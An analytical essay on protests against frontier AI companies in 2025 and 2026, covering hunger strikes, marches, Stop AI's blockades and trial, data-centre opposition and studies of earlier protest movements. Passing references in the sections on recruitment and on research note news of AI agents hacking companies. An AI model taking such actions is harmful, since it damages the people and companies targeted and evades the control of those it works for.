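Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025, living on water, electrolytes and vitamins. Thubron's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (2025) reports that he delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to end the race. A few days later, Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fainted and ended his fast after about a week on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, but Anthropic did not pause its work, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*.

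Trazzi had asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. Four months later, Hassabis expressed conditional support for a pause in an interview. This was fairly close to what Trazzi wanted, but Hassabis set a stricter condition and was answering a question, not making a pledge. No public evidence links his answer to the hunger strike.

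Almost no one would doubt the sincerity of a man who fasts for a month, but an executive can still think he is wrong. A fast by three people also gives a company little reason to expect trouble from its customers or staff.

### How many people came

Marches draw more people, though still not many. In February 2026 protesters walked from OpenAI's London office to Google's and Meta's, calling on company heads to publicly support a pause. In November another London march went from the BBC to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

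In San Francisco, protesters have usually gone from one company to the next. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes photographs of the July march. In September, protesters finished at City Hall, where they urged the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (IBTimes UK) and *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* (UA.News) cover the protests on 19 November, when Anthropic listed its shares.

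| Date | Place | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Foot |
| September 2025 | San Francisco and London (hunger strikes) | 3 | The San Francisco Standard |
| February 2026 | London | Over 300 | Anews |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens | Africanews |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | Enikos |
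| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | Over 100 | IBTimes UK |
| 19 November 2026 | New York | About 30 | UA.News |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Anews |

"Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so it is impossible to say which march was the largest. Reporters also count at different times. UA.News, citing the Guardian, put the San Francisco crowd at about three dozen by 11 a.m. on the day of the listing, far fewer than the total in the table. Stop The AI Race had announced gatherings in about 20 cities for 14 November, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin, but the announcement doesn't establish how many took place.

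The protests have grown a great deal since 2023, but did not clearly grow during 2026. Turnout on 17 September was surprisingly low, given that Jacob Coxon had resigned nine days earlier and nearly eight in ten Americans in one poll favoured slowing or stopping AI. That march was on a Thursday, when most people work, whereas the marches on 11 July and 14 November were on Saturdays. People who favour slowing or stopping AI are also not necessarily willing to spend an afternoon marching.

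### Blockades, arrests and a trial

Stop AI's members expect to be arrested and use the arrests to get attention. On Saturday 22 February 2025, they chained shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down outside. Police arrested three people, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The offices were closed that day, so the blockade is very unlikely to have slowed any research.

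The defendants admitted blocking OpenAI and hoped to use their trial to warn the public. In November 2025 a member of their defence team handed Sam Altman a subpoena while he was on stage in San Francisco, which made national news. Reichstadter was arrested again that December for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old who had taught computing at a local college, was the first to stand trial in the city. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The jury found her guilty on all four counts, including trespassing and unlawful assembly, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Her lawyer said the judge dismissed one count, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns. The judge sentenced her to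 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her disappointed in humans. But the jurors were deciding whether she had broken the law, and they could have believed everything Russell said about AI and still convicted her. She announced her sentence to about 20 supporters outside City Hall and said the group was shifting its attention to legislators because they were the ones who needed to stop the companies.

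Stop AI was still using blockades on 19 November 2026, when its members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that San Francisco police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and issued citations. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo had taken part in an earlier rally there, which called for a ban on recursive self-improvement but did not block the doors. Organisers said police had arrested several people at a separate protest outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*.

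### What the protests changed

There is no public evidence that a street protest has changed a decision at an AI company. OpenAI did not respond when KQED asked about Stop AI's campaign. Two days before Anthropic's IPO, Stop AI members sang outside the company's headquarters, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

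Some of what the protesters wanted happened later. Stop The AI Race asked company heads for a conditional pause in March, and in September Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Eleven days after the listing protest, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait briefly before using new models to help build their successors. But Anthropic was considering such measures before protesters sat down in its doorway. It had already written in its share prospectus that letting AI design its next generation unsupervised would be unsafe, and had discussed possible policy changes to keep humans in control.

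The protests have drawn news coverage. Reichstadter argues that blocking OpenAI's doors drew worldwide attention, and without the arrests there would have been no trial and no subpoena served on stage. Yet the most newsworthy facts have often come from inside the companies. When PauseAI protested at Downing Street in September 2026, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) led with an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the danger.

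It is harder to find a politician whom a protest has influenced. On the day of that Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of the industry's own experts at the forefront of developing AI. Nine days after the November march to his door, Andy Burnham promised to seek an international agreement on safety, but his office credited the AI Security Institute and company heads. Within a week of the protest for a treaty, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in China and spoke of joint guardrails, but they did not agree to a treaty.

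Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days in September. Foot attributes the surge to Coxon's warning and to news of AI agents hacking companies. The London march two months later drew hundreds, so only a small share of the recruits can have come. They had a group to join because a few people had kept it going when hardly anyone was interested. Miller recalls that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, came to its first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023. If they had decided that two people could make no difference, the recruits of 2026 would have had to find or start another group.

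### Local opposition to data centres

People who oppose a data centre near their homes can often influence a specific decision. A developer may need a council to rezone farmland or supply water, and a councillor who votes for an unpopular project can lose the next election. In September 2025 Google withdrew plans for a data centre on more than 450 acres of Indianapolis just before the council was to vote, because it expected to lose. The next month Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback.

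These were victories for the neighbours, but they probably did little to slow frontier AI. Microsoft said it would look for another site in the region, and it was already building a very large AI data centre a few miles away. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for a project called Project Blue. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

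Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company's computing power triples every year and that local opposition to its sites leaves it with 10 per cent less than it planned. It would reach the planned level about five weeks late, the time it takes to grow by a ninth at that rate. If opponents blocked half of the planned computing power, the delay would be more than seven months. The company could also protect its training runs by giving its customers less capacity, so the effect on frontier models might be smaller still. To cause a long delay, opponents would have to win in many places at once and keep the company from building abroad.

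Humans First, a conservative group led by the former Tea Party organiser Amy Kremer, drove a bus more than 8,000 miles around the United States, making over 35 stops in five weeks. The tour ended with a protest in San Francisco, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. The group's members have challenged Trump from within his own movement; he calls AI and data centres a source of great wealth. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited by Al Bayan, local resistance over electricity bills could slow data-centre construction, including in small towns in Missouri where Google and Amazon plan to invest.

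But Humans First wants something different from PauseAI. A senior adviser to the group said it was not against AI itself and wanted the places that host data centres to benefit from them. A company could satisfy many local opponents by paying for its own power supply, and then train whatever models it liked. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction can honestly support these campaigns, but may well lose allies once electricity bills fall.

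### Disputes about honesty, tone and focus

Protesters ask strangers to trust them about a technical danger, and factual mistakes can undermine that trust. In early 2024 Holly Elmore of PauseAI US organised a protest at OpenAI over its dealings with the Pentagon. Her press release wrongly accused the company of breaking its charter, the document that sets out its mission, when it had only changed its usage policy. She corrected the copies she could find and told the protesters' group chat, but went ahead with the protest. One of the protesters thought this was not enough and accused her of misleading people. Elmore called the error stupid but denied any attempt to deceive.

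People soon began arguing about tone as well. Elmore accused many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money, of being too afraid of losing status to oppose AI companies. Some who shared her worries replied that shouting at potential allies rarely wins them over.

One of Elmore's critics thought society might get only one chance at a pause, and should save it until AI was greatly speeding up its own development. Elmore answered that no one can reliably time a demand, and that a pause would become more popular as people grew more familiar with the idea. The case for waiting is weaker now that AI is measurably speeding up research at Anthropic.

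Organisers also have to decide how many other causes to include. At the New York protest on listing day, demonstrators carried flags that linked a freeze on AI with ending war and abolishing the US immigration enforcement agency. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to a London march on 5 December with separate blocs for climate, anti-racist and trade union campaigners. It lists misinformation, surveillance and data centres among its concerns. A broad protest may attract people who wouldn't march about superintelligence. But a government could respond by passing a law on copyright or surveillance without restricting frontier development.

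Some doubt that protesting outside the companies can work. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, suggested on the day of the listing that some Anthropic employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". He may be right about some of them, but others had signed petitions and publicly supported Coxon. The September marchers called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, which could alienate sympathetic employees who think they do more good by staying.

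### Threats and Stop AI's response

Stop AI says on its website that "non-violent resistance is the only answer". In November 2025 the group publicly accused Kirchner, one of its founders, of assaulting another member. It said the attack and his statements had made members fear he might get a weapon and use it against employees of companies trying to build superintelligence. The day before the group made this accusation, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed came from him. Kirchner had also missed a court hearing over the blockades, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. KQED reported the assault and the threats as allegations.

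Stop AI said it still cared about Kirchner, who announced he was no longer part of the group. Stop AI risked its reputation by making its fears public to protect people at the companies it opposed.

A person who thinks an AI company is about to kill everyone may see violence as self-defence. Violence against a company's staff is wrong, and it would not stop the race to build AI, because other people and rival companies would carry on. It would also give governments a reason to treat peaceful protesters as a threat, and make employees who are worried about AI less willing to be seen with them.

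## What studies of other protest movements found

Marches against AI companies are too recent and too small, at a few hundred people, to show much about what protest can achieve. Older movements offer more evidence, but it is hard to interpret because people tend to march when opinion is already moving their way. Legislators who notice that shift may change their votes whether or not anybody marches. If Parliament passes a law on AI, for example, the marchers may get credit for a change caused by alarm about AI agents hacking companies.

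Researchers can't choose at random which towns have large protests and which have small ones, but bad weather sometimes has a similar effect, which lets them compare what happened next.

### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held its first large national protests on 15 April 2009. Somewhere between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used that day's rain to estimate what the rallies achieved. Rain keeps some people at home, and whether it falls on a county on one particular day should have nothing to do with the county's politics. The researchers worked in four steps:

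1. They called a county rainy if at least 0.1 inches fell that day, which gave them 588 rainy counties and 2,170 dry ones.
2. They adjusted for how often it rains in each county in April, because wet regions may differ politically from dry ones. They also adjusted for population, income, race and earlier election results.
3. They checked that rain reduced attendance. On average 0.16 per cent of a county's people protested, and rain cut this by 0.08 percentage points, or about half.
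4. They compared what happened later in the rainy and dry counties, and divided each difference by the difference in attendance to get the effect of one extra protester.

In the November 2010 House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was about 1 percentage point higher where it had not rained on the rallies. That is about 12 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have worked mainly by getting more conservatives to vote.

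Politicians responded as well. Representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 votes that a conservative group used to score them. Democrats in dry districts were also 9 percentage points more likely to retire before the election.

The extra protesters mattered even though they came only because the sun was out. Madestam and colleagues think this is because people met at the rallies and went on to organise. Counties that stayed dry had about 13 per cent more local organisers the following year, and roughly twice the turnout at the next round of rallies. If politicians had treated a big rally merely as information about public opinion, its influence should have faded as they got better information, but it did not. If Madestam and colleagues are right, people who run an AI march should care at least as much about signing up volunteers as about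 the size of the crowd.

The estimate of 12 votes depends on rain affecting elections only through attendance. Rain may also make a rally less inspiring for those who come, or attract fewer reporters, in which case 12 is too high. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2025) raises this problem for all studies that use weather in this way. It reviews 289 of them, lists 194 other ways weather might affect the results, and finds that plausible effects of this kind are often large enough to overturn published findings.

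Neighbouring counties also tend to get the same weather and to vote alike. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows with simulated data that this can make standard tests find a nonexistent effect in up to 99 per cent of cases. Madestam and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their analysis using rainfall from 627 other April days, when there were no rallies. Only 2.9 per cent of those days produced an overall effect as large as the real one. For Republican votes alone, the figure was 9.1 per cent. It is therefore fairly likely that the rallies mattered, but less certain how many votes they won.

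At the Tea Party's rate of about 12 votes per protester, a march of 150 people in San Francisco would gain about 1,800 votes. But the Tea Party's supporters could vote for Republicans almost everywhere, while neither American party as a whole supports stopping frontier AI.

### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He argues that protesters can get a subject into the news even when they have little power, but that their tactics influence how journalists describe it. Peaceful protests led to stories about rights, while violent protests led to stories about riots.

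He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties further away, and used the Democratic share of the presidential vote as a rough measure of support for civil rights. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white, peaceful protests nearby raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points. Violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

Wasow also used rain to study the violence that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. He estimates that the 137 violent protests that month lowered the Democratic vote in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few protests, had no detectable effect on the vote. In simpler comparisons that did not use rain, the loss was less than 2 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Assuming a loss of about 2 points, he simulated that year's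 presidential election 10,000 times without the violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

The evidence on peaceful protest is weaker. Wasow could not use the rain to test it, because his data include few peaceful protests in April 1968. Similar-looking counties may also differ in unmeasured ways. Violence has not always driven voters away. The political scientist Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased support for spending on public schools. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's findings to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

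The protests that Wasow classed as violent involved injuries or damage to property. His results are another reason to think that an attack on an AI company's staff would set the cause back, but we can learn little from them about sitting in front of a company's door. The peaceful protesters he studied won the most attention when police or vigilantes attacked them, and civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to lose their tempers. AI protesters lack that advantage. In November 2026, for example, the San Francisco police gave Stop AI's members citations.

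### The 3.5 per cent rule

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, once believed that only force could bring about major political change, Nicholasen reports in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan later spent two years collecting data on violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Peaceful campaigns could attract more kinds of people and win over some of their opponents' supporters.

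Chenoweth later noticed that governments had almost always given way once 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a campaign's largest event. Robson (2019) told a wide audience in *The '3.5% rule'* that movements of this size had never failed. About 12 million people make up 3.5 per cent of the United States population.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, cautions that participation by 3.5 per cent of the population is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached that level, and an uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population joined it. A crowd may also grow because the government already looks weak, in which case people joined partly because victory was likely.

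The rule is a poor guide to AI policy because the campaigns behind it were trying to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes it as a finding about authoritarian governments. A dictator falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying, which an enormous peaceful crowd can persuade them to do. An elected government that dislikes a march about AI doesn't face that danger and can wait for the next election. In February 2003 about a million people, or 1.7 per cent of Britain's population, marched in London against invading Iraq, and the invasion began the next month.

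Chenoweth, quoted by Commons Library, also calls mass participation "the tip of the iceberg", meaning that many more people support a movement than take part in it. The campaign against AI has that wider support, at least in polls, but very few people take part.

The reason dictators fall may be more useful here than the percentage. An AI company needs its researchers much as a dictator needs soldiers, so a mass refusal to work would probably threaten the company more than a march past its office. Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that the vast majority of successful nonviolent movements combined demonstrations with other methods, including strikes.

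### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

Stop AI blocks doors, a tactic PauseAI does not use, and PauseAI's members have reason to wonder how the blockades affect support for their group. The effect of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates is called the radical flank effect, and it could help or hurt the moderates.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change, to test whether a radical group affects support for moderates in the same movement. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group. The description of the moderate group was always the same, but people supported it more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The contrast made the moderate group seem less radical, and people identified with it more. Radical aims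 did not have this effect. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not.

In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme tactics, including blocking roads, made people less willing to support the movement that used them. The two results are compatible, because radicals can make themselves unpopular while making a separate, calmer group look better. But the calmer group benefits only if the public can tell the two apart. Someone who sees only "AI protesters" on the news may well blame PauseAI for what Stop AI does.

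Studies of real protests have had mixed results. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose by around 3 percentage points, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The researchers had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so something else that month could explain part of the rise.

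Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared Germans who happened to answer a survey just before a climate protest with those who answered just after. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests, which included marches and civil disobedience. They found no group whose concern fell. But polls by More in Common, a research organisation, found that support for Germany's climate movement halved, from 68 per cent in 2021 to 34 per cent in 2023. Activists were gluing themselves to roads in those years, though energy prices had also risen sharply. A blockade may therefore draw attention to a danger while turning people against the movement that warns of it. None of this research measured whether a law changed.

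### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks that each complied. This is the closest historical parallel to the demand for an AI treaty. Neither country had to disarm first or trust the other, so the proposal appealed to many people who feared the Soviet Union, and a mass movement quickly formed around it.

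| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Voters in part of western Massachusetts support a freeze, including many who also vote for Ronald Reagan |
| June 1982 | Up to a million people rally in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament |
| August 1982 | The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 |
| Autumn 1982 | Voters in nine of the ten states with a referendum on a freeze support it |
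| May 1983 | A newly elected House passes a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 |
| October 1983 | The Senate rejects a freeze by 58 votes to 40 |
| November 1984 | Walter Mondale, who supports a freeze, loses 49 of the 50 states to Reagan |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles |

If one representative had changed sides in August 1982, the vote would have ended in a tie. But a resolution was easier to win than a change in policy. The resolution the House passed in 1983 had no legal force, and its wording was loose enough for supporters of new weapons to vote for it. The House approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, later in the same month that it passed the resolution.

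The 1987 treaty required the two countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total, and to let inspectors watch. For those missiles, it went further than the freeze Forsberg had asked for. But it did not enact the freeze as a whole, because it left most nuclear weapons in place and both countries could go on testing and building others.

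Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Lawrence Wittner gives it a great deal of credit. Reagan took office hostile to arms control, but in April 1982, as the protests grew, he declared that a nuclear war could not be won and told the protesters he was with them. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that the administration saw the freeze as a serious threat in Congress to its weapons programme. Wittner adds that Gorbachev listened to scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Knopf makes the narrower claim that public pressure helped bring the administration into talks on long-range weapons in 1982.

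Beth Fischer gives more weight to Reagan himself, arguing that he changed course by January 1984 because events the previous autumn had frightened him. One was a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Other historians credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons, or the American military build-up that put pressure on him.

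The dates are consistent with the American movement having played a modest role. Reagan proposed abolishing the medium-range missiles in November 1981, seven months before the New York rally, so the rally cannot have given him the idea. Huge protests in Western Europe that autumn may have encouraged him to make the offer, though many people expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which it did at first. The movement probably did more to get Reagan to negotiate than to get the treaty signed, since the Soviet Union agreed only after it had a new leader.

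### What carries over to AI

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the effect of AI protests on votes, policy or companies. The rainfall method would not work yet, because it needs hundreds of rallies on the same day, and the most Stop The AI Race has announced for one day is about 20. Researchers could more easily repeat the radical flank experiments by showing people a news story about a Stop AI blockade and asking what they think of PauseAI.

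AI protests differ from the freeze campaign most obviously in size. The New York rally was more than a thousand times larger than any AI march so far, and Congress still did not pass a binding freeze. The Tea Party study found that smaller gatherings had an effect, but they averaged about 800 people in each county that had one, and they happened all over the country at once.

AI may also develop too quickly for a movement to grow in the same way. The 1987 treaty came five and a half years after the New York rally, and the Tea Party had a year and a half to turn its rallies into votes. Some AI researchers fear explosive progress within two years. However, AI companies have paused some training within weeks of a serious incident, so a movement that already has a specific demand could use the next incident to press for it.

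Opponents of an AI pause say it would help China, much as Reagan's officials said in the 1980s that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. Forsberg answered by demanding that both countries freeze, and campaigners for an AI treaty likewise want it to cover both the US and China. Chinese citizens have little freedom to demand a treaty from their government, but Soviet citizens had little too, and their government still changed its policy. Compliance will probably be harder to check than it was then, because satellites could count missile silos and can find large data centres, but can't show what the chips inside are computing.

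Governments controlled the nuclear missiles, whereas a handful of executives control frontier AI and depend on staff who may share the protesters' fears. But a nuclear freeze would have saved both governments money and taken away nothing the public used, while a limit on AI would cost the companies revenue and make their customers wait longer for better models.
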